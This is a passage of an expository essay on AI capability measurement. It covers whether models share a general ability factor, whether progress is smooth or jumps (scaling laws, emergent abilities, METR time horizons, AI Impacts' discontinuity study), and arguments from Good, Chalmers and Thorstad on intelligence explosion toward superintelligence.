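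Models released at the same time can still differ greatly in size, because companies sell small, cheap models alongside large ones. The large ones are usually better at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac's results are less affected by release dates, because they drew their 591 models from a larger collection in which half had appeared within the previous 147 days. But they found that a model's score on the general factor rose with its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), with diminishing gains as models grew. Neither study compares only models of equal size or training compute.

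Whether to compare only models of equal size and computing power depends on the question. If more computing power makes a model better at everything, then AI abilities do rise together, as the claim that they lie on a single scale requires. Comparing models of equal size and computing power would test whether skill at one task still goes with skill at another when resources are the same.

Krakauer argues that the common factor is now weakening. It explained 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from the year to March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven models from the following six months, when companies had begun to specialise. With groups this small, one or two unusual models could produce the difference. Only four models came from the period after September 2024, too few for a statistical test.

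Krakauer also finds that after subtracting the common factor, 7 of the 10 pairs of tests are negatively correlated, and concludes that models gain in one ability by losing in another. Much of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The common factor weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero, and numbers that add up to zero cannot all rise together. If they vary equally, their average correlation must be −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The two pairs that stay clearly positive are more informative: competition mathematics with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. These look like two smaller groups of related skills in addition to the common factor.

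### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The evidence for uneven ability comes from comparing each model with people. *A Definition of AGI* takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of research on how test scores correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
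| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

(Fourati's calculation from the same scores gave GPT-5 a total of 58.) Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In a person, full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories would suggest a brain injury. Some of the gaps have more to do with the inputs a product accepts than with cognitive ability. GPT-4, for example, could not process sound.

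The scale also can't measure improvement beyond full marks, which GPT-5 already had for mathematics, so the models that solved famous open problems in 2026 could not have scored higher. The project's website gives no scores for models later than GPT-5, so it is unclear whether the gap in memory has narrowed. Gaps of the same number of points may also take different amounts of work to close. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* distinguishes gaps that ordinary engineering could close from gaps that would need a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as the transformer.

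### Easy questions that models get wrong

Newer evidence on the models of 2026 covers fewer abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four: an original and three close variants, which might change a name or rearrange a picture.

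The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions four times. By this standard the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92. The average would have been only about 60 per cent if every answer had been equally likely to be wrong, but a model's errors tend to fall on the same few questions, some of which it gets wrong every time.

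Nobody gave people the consistency test, so this does not show that the best models are less reliable than people. Four people tried each original question once, and on the questions in the final exam they were right 91 per cent of the time. If their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how uneven the models are overall.

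Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. On the full set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84 per cent) and least accurate on mathematics and following procedures (76 per cent). Models had the reverse order, falling from 98 per cent on mathematics to 83 per cent on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were correlated at −0.64, so the categories people found easier tended to be harder for models.

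Kelly and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its consistency score by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. A correlation between models can have many causes, but here only the effort changed, so the result is strong evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different things.

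Even so, the models that were better at mathematics were usually better at vision too. The published consistency scores for the two categories have a correlation of 0.87 across all 18 models and 0.73 among the best nine. All 18 came out within about four months, so release dates can explain little of the correlation. Model size may explain much more, because the list runs from each company's cheapest models to its flagships.

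The gap between the two categories is also closing, as successive versions of the same models show:

| Model | Mathematics and procedures | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5%, then 98.3% | 73.9%, then 90.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, then GPT-6.2 Sol | 93.3%, then 96.0% | 67.9%, then 81.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, then 5.2 | 70.8%, then 83.3% | 30.5%, then 62.4% |

Each gap between the mathematics and vision scores roughly halved in points, partly because the mathematics scores had little room left to rise. The failure rate fell by 40 to 46 per cent in both categories for Sol and Fable, and it fell further in mathematics than in vision for Astra. The two abilities improved at similar rates, and vision remained the weaker one.

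### Ranking models and placing people

The common factor and the uneven profiles are compatible because correlations don't depend on averages. If every model's vision score dropped by 20 points, vision would correlate with mathematics exactly as before. A common factor means that models that are better than others at one thing tend to be better at the rest. It doesn't determine how a typical model compares with a typical person at any of them.

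Haznitrama and colleagues found that AI abilities rise together in some ways and separately in others. They found a single general factor, but they also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to examine memory, reasoning and mental flexibility. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen those known to be empty. Eleven people found it hardest to remember their earlier moves, and with a written record they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes only as a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with the picture alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. The description contained no new information, so GPT-5's difficulty was in using what the picture already showed.

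This makes it hard to mark the human level on an index like Epoch AI's. Ho and colleagues' formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all test-takers. That works fairly well for models, because mostly the same tasks are hard for all of them. It would fail for a group that included people, because counting objects in a photograph is easy for people and hard for many models, while the reverse is true of long logical deductions. People could still be placed on the index, but their position would depend heavily on how many questions of each kind it contained.

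### What g shows in people

The evidence for g in people is much stronger. Researchers have found it in many populations using many sets of tests, and Krakauer cites work in which separately designed sets produced almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95. g also helps predict school results and job performance. The AI index has more modest support of this kind. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the length of task that models could complete, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 62 per cent for the typical single benchmark. But newer models both score higher on the index and complete longer tasks, so differences in release date probably inflate these figures too.

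After more than a century, psychologists still disagree about what g is. Some think it is a real property of the brain, such as the efficiency of its nerve cells. Others, following Godfrey Thomson, think each test draws on many small processes, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Both theories predict the same positive correlations. A common factor in AI could likewise come from one underlying ability, from overlapping skills, or from companies training their models on similar data. The common factor explains a larger share of the variation in scores among AI models than among people, but that does not mean the models are more general than people.

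Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor measures intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has already learned. They also point out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for a pattern of correlations that exists at every level of ability, whereas most people in AI use it for a level of ability. In the psychologists' sense, even a set of very weak models could have general intelligence if the models that scored higher on one test also tended to score higher on the others.

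Researchers have also found a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer. They can use the dogs' factor to rank one dog against another, but not to place dogs and people on one scale, because it comes from tests of dogs. A common factor among AI models has the same limit. It supports ranking models against each other, but the single-scale claim also requires placing people on the same scale.

### Measurements that could settle the question

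Epoch AI describes two possible explanations of why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That would support the deep world only if the mathematical skill came without extra training in mathematics.

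Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained for, and seeing whether the results follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders because they do not know what the training data contain. A developer could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on the usual mixture of tasks and the other on a mixture with much more programming. If the second copy also became better at vision, planning and social judgement, that would support the deep explanation. If only its programming improved, abilities would be rising together mainly because companies pay to improve them all.

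To show where people fit, people and models have to take the same tests, which neither experiment would involve. The plan by Burnell and colleagues for measuring ten faculties comes closest. An independent body would check a set of unpublished tasks, and a large, representative sample of adults would take them under the same conditions as the AI systems. So far they have published only invented profiles as illustrations, and they say that good tests are still missing for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

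With such data, researchers could check whether the tasks that are hardest for people are also hardest for models of similar age and training compute. If the order were about the same, a single scale could cover both people and models. The results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that the order differs, but Kelly and colleagues chose its questions to expose the models' weaknesses. A fair test would need to choose tasks without regard to whether people or models fail them.

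## Does general ability arrive gradually or in jumps?

When AI models get better at many things together, the improvement could come in small steps, as the smoothness claim holds, or in a sudden jump. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so researchers can test this only on particular measures, and the same progress can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

### Reasons to expect a jump

The best-known argument for a jump is based on the rapid rise from apes to humans. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have built cities and walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If a modest change to a brain could have such large effects, so might a modest change to an AI system.

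AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which was online by 2018 and assesses eleven arguments for a jump, gives two replies. The first is that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and on that measure humans may not be so far ahead of earlier hominids. Evolution did not select for science or engineering, but AI developers do aim for the abilities that set humans apart, so they would probably build weaker humanlike systems first. The second is that much of humanity's success may come from groups, because language lets people share inventions and pass them on. If language was the decisive step, today's models already have it, so the comparison with human evolution gives less reason to expect another jump.

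A related argument is that if a brain three times as large made such a difference through size alone, adding hardware to an AI system might too. But developers who knew that extra hardware brought outsized gains would already be using a great deal of it, and would be unlikely to leave such a cheap improvement until the end.

General intelligence might also depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, which suggests that the design is not very complicated. AI Impacts thinks this is a weak argument, because people have invented many simple things and few of them caused a jump. It also considers that deep learning may already be the idea. In that case, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which would normally produce gradual progress.

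Another argument is that generality is a property a system either has or lacks. Agüera y Arcas's comparison with ENIAC implies that AI has already crossed this threshold, but others expect the crossing in the future. They argue that a system below the threshold can only apply and refine the concepts it has learned, and needs outside feedback to correct it. In their view, a system above the threshold can form new concepts and build on them to form others, so it can keep extending its understanding by itself.

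A nuclear chain reaction shows how a small change can have this effect. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.99 others to split, the reaction shrinks to almost nothing after 1,000 rounds, but if the average is 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. A tiny, smooth increase in that average is enough to make a lump of uranium explode.

Someone can accept that generality is all or nothing in this sense and still expect no jump in ability. The skills that make a system general may improve steadily, and a system just past the threshold may be only slightly more useful than one just below it. AI research also already has feedback loops, since better models help researchers build the next ones, and it is unclear why a new loop would be much stronger. The history of language models fits gradual improvement better than a sharp threshold. GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task but did most of them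 badly, and its successors improved over several years.

### The slightly worse version

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change in 2018 on the grounds that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Many companies want extremely capable AI and can earn money from partial success, so they have little reason to wait. The extremely capable system will then arrive in a world that the slightly worse one has already changed.

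The same reasoning applies to copying, which can make an existing jump more important but does not create one. A developer can run a finished model on thousands of machines at once. AI Impacts compares this to the release of a new audio player, which can spread to every computer quickly but on each one replaces a player that was nearly as good.

Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes, and only a small part to breakthroughs such as the transformer. If no single change matters much, a developer who finds one gets only slightly ahead.

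Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives reasons to doubt this picture. It discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network for processing sequences. At about 10^15 operations of training, switching to the transformer helped as much as using about 6 times the computation. At 10^17, it helped as much as using 28 times the computation. Extrapolating to the scale at which Google introduced the transformer in 2017 gives a figure of about 91 times.

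Some ideas give a larger advantage on more powerful computers. If researchers find such an idea early, it produces gradual progress, because its advantage grows as computers improve. An equally important idea found today could deliver most of its advantage at once, because computers are already very powerful. Developers usually try new methods on small models first, which would give them some warning, though these trials might understate the idea's importance.

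### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) also looked for jumps in the history of technology, to see how often they happen. The researchers collected promising examples, found a measure with historical data for each, and extrapolated the earlier trend. They defined the size of a jump as how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, and the jump is worth 95 years.

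The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 (32%) |

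Ten events caused the 14 large, robust jumps. In 1945, for example, nuclear weapons raised the energy released per unit of explosive to about 4,500 times that of TNT. Chemical explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from half of TNT's value to twice it. About 14 per cent of all progress on the average trend came from jumps of this kind.

These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author supposed that about a third of those, or 8 per cent of all 50, would pass a stricter test. But Grace (2020), who led the AI Impacts research, says in her summary, *Discontinuous progress in history*, that jumps were more common than she had thought. AI Impacts assessed the AGI arguments before these counts, when it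 had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, so it was a little too confident that jumps are extremely rare.

The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, whose 2012 success began the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its competition, although that trend covered a very short period.

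Grace also noticed that jumps are often followed by faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For instance, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, people who see a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterwards.

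AI Impacts was not convinced by any of the arguments that AGI would be an exception, though it considered the question open. Its replies to the remaining arguments were as follows:

| Argument for a jump at AGI | Reply |
|---|---|
| AI that improves AI would create a feedback loop. | Feedback loops are common, and few grow fast enough to dominate everything else. |
| Finding a design for AGI takes more computing power than running it, so the finder could run vast numbers of copies. | The copies would replace systems that were only somewhat worse. |
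| A new kind of technology can be impressive from the first version. | If the impressive feature mattered, broader measures such as profit would jump too, and they rarely do. |
| AlphaZero may have been a jump in playing several games with one system. | AI Impacts had not checked, and one case would be weak evidence about AGI. |
| By the time AI can replace a worker, it will be far better than people at parts of the job. | People can often use AI for those parts earlier, as drivers do with navigation. |
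| Steady technical progress can cross a threshold at which it becomes far more valuable. | Developers will spend heavily to reach such a threshold, which offsets much of the gain. |
| Overtaking humans would be a threshold of that kind. | People differ widely in skill, and machines overtake them at different tasks at different times. |

The reply about navigation is the least convincing, as AI Impacts partly admits. If a computer thinks very fast but drives badly, a human driver cannot make use of its speed. Where a job needs every skill in the same system, the machine's strengths may go unused until it is good enough at all of them.

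### Scaling laws

The best evidence for smooth progress in AI comes from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. The usual measure of performance is pretraining loss. During pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text, so better predictions give a lower loss.

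In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan, working with OpenAI, and several colleagues found that loss falls in a regular way as training computation grows:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which lowers it by about 11 per cent. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, but the relation between resources and loss remained regular.

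Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Genewein and colleagues caution that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

A smooth fall in a language model's loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in its abilities. A small improvement in predicting text could in principle take the model from failing at arithmetic to succeeding.

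### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and other institutions called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. The team found dozens of similar cases and suggested that still larger models might gain abilities nobody expected.

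Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted the wrong digits in each answer, GPT-3's arithmetic improved steadily with model size. More than 92 per cent of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two marking schemes, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the right option first. Schaeffer's team also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similarly strict measure.

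Their explanation is clearest in a task with many steps. If a model gets each of 30 steps right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets them all right with probability p^30.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

The average number of correct steps rises by only a tenth from the first row to the last, while the chance of a fully correct answer rises about 17-fold. A researcher who tested three models and marked only the final answers would see an ability appear almost from nowhere. (A model that can notice and correct its own errors would do better than these figures.)

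Wei and colleagues had also warned that exact marking could disguise gradual improvement, so the two teams disagreed less about the data than the titles of their papers suggest. Later work has shown that marking explains many of the jumps but probably not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed near chance on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved, even when the measure gave partial credit. Also in 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a smaller model on a task (training it further on examples) could reveal an ability before it appeared in ordinary use. In some cases they could predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

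A clearer jump happens during the training of a single model. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Induction heads form in a short period early in training, just as the model's ability to learn from its context improves sharply. The change also appears as a bump in the loss, so a strict marking scheme cannot be the cause. But even very small transformers go through this change, so it produces no comparable jump from one released model to the next. A smooth loss curve can also be the average of many small jumps in different skills, each too small to show in the total.

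### When a finer measure is smooth

Schaeffer and colleagues called emergent abilities a "mirage", which is misleading if it suggests that nothing important changed. An accountant has no use for a sum with one wrong digit, so strict marking is right for that purpose. A model whose chance of a correct answer rises from 4 to 74 per cent has become useful, even if its accuracy per step increased smoothly.

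The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a good example from Grace's study of a jump that came from steady progress in range and speed. Early aeroplanes became faster and could fly further each year, but until one could cover about 1,600 miles, their speed made no difference to the time it took to cross the ocean. Then the record average speed for a crossing jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

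A finer measure that changes smoothly mainly makes a jump easier to predict. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast the sudden increase in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, because a ballistic missile must reach a certain speed to fly that far. But AI researchers often identify the right measure only after the ability has appeared, and they may not know how many steps a task contains or how accurate each step must be. Until they know these things, a smooth trend gives them little practical warning.

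A jump in performance is also different from a jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Nuclear weapons were far more powerful by weight than earlier explosives, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. Similarly, an AI system that can finally do a whole job may offer little more value for money if it costs nearly as much as the person who did the job before.

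### The length of tasks

The most closely watched measure of AI progress is based on how long tasks take people. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

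The growth might be exponential because errors compound over the steps of a task. A model that is 90 per cent accurate on each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 95 per cent accuracy it can manage about 14 steps with the same chance of success, and at 99 per cent about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, so a steady percentage fall in errors would be enough to produce METR's trend.

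The choice of scale can also create an apparent jump in METR's figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to jump between 3 and 30 minutes.

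METR's newer figures show faster growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. These tasks are far longer than 30 minutes, so Fithian's easy range cannot explain growth at this level.

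Measurement is harder for long tasks, though. In an update early in the year, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Without harder tasks that the model would fail, METR could not tell how much better it was than its predecessors, and an apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. The longer tasks in the November update help with this.

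Models' results are less impressive on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based projections of the length of task that models can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected lengths for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. Part of the gap may reflect the tasks themselves, since staff may give a model work that nobody could complete. But the benchmark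 trend is a poor guide to how fast models are improving at messier work.

### A change of pace in 2024

Progress on several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked which best predicted later results. For three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

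This resembles Grace's pattern of a jump followed by faster growth. However, the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train a model by trial and error. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it might have missed a change. Developers also began using more trial-and-error training and more computation per answer within the same few months, so the jump may have had several causes.

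The change is much harder to see in pretraining loss. Figures from Kaplan's article, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out in a table, compare the loss of several models with their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

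OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, a measure of error in predicting text. They also scored above GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than they do. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss, the finer measure, stayed smooth in these cases because it measures only the first stage of training, while much of the recent gain has come from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows.

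Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms contribute more to the yearly growth of effective compute than either better hardware or rising investment. This weakens one argument for smooth progress, because companies can plan chip purchases years ahead but can't plan when researchers will have good ideas. Progress that depends on new ideas stays smooth only if researchers keep finding many small ones.

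Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

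None of these changes comes close to a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which requires ten years of progress at once for even a moderate jump. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, that much progress would make the tasks a model can do about 145,000 times as long. A model that could do 50-minute tasks would have to be followed by one that could do tasks of about 60 working years. AI could therefore transform most office work without producing anything that AI Impacts would count as a discontinuity. On the evidence so far, AI progress has been fast and fairly continuous, with at least one sharp change of pace.

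### How to recognise a jump

When a large model shows a surprising new ability, developers could check whether it arrived gradually by training a series of smaller models with the same method. If the ability grew quickly but steadily, the smaller models should have weaker versions of it, at least on tests that give partial credit. If it arrived in a true jump, none of the smaller models would have it, even after fine-tuning, and it would then appear at nearly full strength. Developers could also run these tests on the copies of a model they save during training.

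When a new model is far better than the last, its developer can also retrain smaller versions of it, leaving out one new method each time. If every omission shrinks the gain a little, the gain came from many small improvements. If leaving out a single method removes most of the gain, that method is a good candidate for the missing insight, and the developer should check whether its advantage grows with scale.

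To recognise a jump in general ability, outsiders need forecasts made in advance. A jump should put a model well above its predicted score on many unrelated tests at once, including tests of judgement and others that developers have not trained for. The acceleration of 2024 does not clearly meet this standard, since WeirdML showed no change. The tests must also include tasks that the new model still fails. Forecasters should date models by when developers trained them, because a company that kept several generations private and then released the latest would otherwise seem to have made a jump.

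Christiano proposed using world economic output to judge whether a takeoff is gradual. In a gradual takeoff, output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If the one-year doubling came first, AI would have gone from a modest economic effect to an overwhelming one with almost nothing in between. The test measures what people most want to know, but its result would come too late to be much use as a warning.

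## Does the same path lead past human level to superintelligence?

The extension claim is that the process that produces human-level AI also leads to superintelligence. Smooth progress up to human level would not establish this, because progress could then stop. The best-known argument for the claim is that machines will take over the work of improving machines. This argument was purely theoretical for half a century, but AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does.

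### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

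Good's argument assumes a machine already far above human level and does not show how AI would get there from human level, a step the continuity thesis depends on. The argument also does not require the same method to work throughout. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which now looks like a good guess, but he declined to predict what principles later machines would use.

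### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing step by distinguishing three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise has an exception for "defeaters" such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for the later ones, so his argument does not depend on AI arriving soon.

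He supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should manage it much faster.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that developers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms and most computer programs are extendible. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

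Copying a brain is a more realistic example of a method that might not lead past human level. Suppose engineers scan a person's brain and simulate it. While the simulation is crude, better scans make it more capable by removing errors. Once it thinks as well as the original, better scans only make it a more faithful copy. The engineers would have human-level AI without knowing how to build anything more intelligent.

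Chalmers accepts that brain copies could still help by running on faster computers, working in large groups, or teaching researchers enough about thinking to design something better. But in the last case, a different method would produce the superintelligence, so the extension claim would be false.

Today's language models resemble brain copies in that they first learn by imitating people, in their case by predicting what people write, and imitation alone might stop producing gains near human level. Trial-and-error training rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way, and it has already helped take language models past human level in mathematics. The mathematics results are weaker evidence about work such as counselling or management, where developers can quickly check an answer only by asking people.

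The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence will never rise more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

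Chalmers also answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale by showing that the argument does not need one. It needs an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. If AI systems kept getting better at programming AI, and this also let them build systems that were better at science, both abilities would improve rapidly. This version of the argument has a narrower conclusion, because it excludes any ability that does not rise with programming, and Chalmers suggests that wisdom might be one.

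### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he disputes that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were many times more intelligent than people.

Thorstad's first objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by spending far more. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

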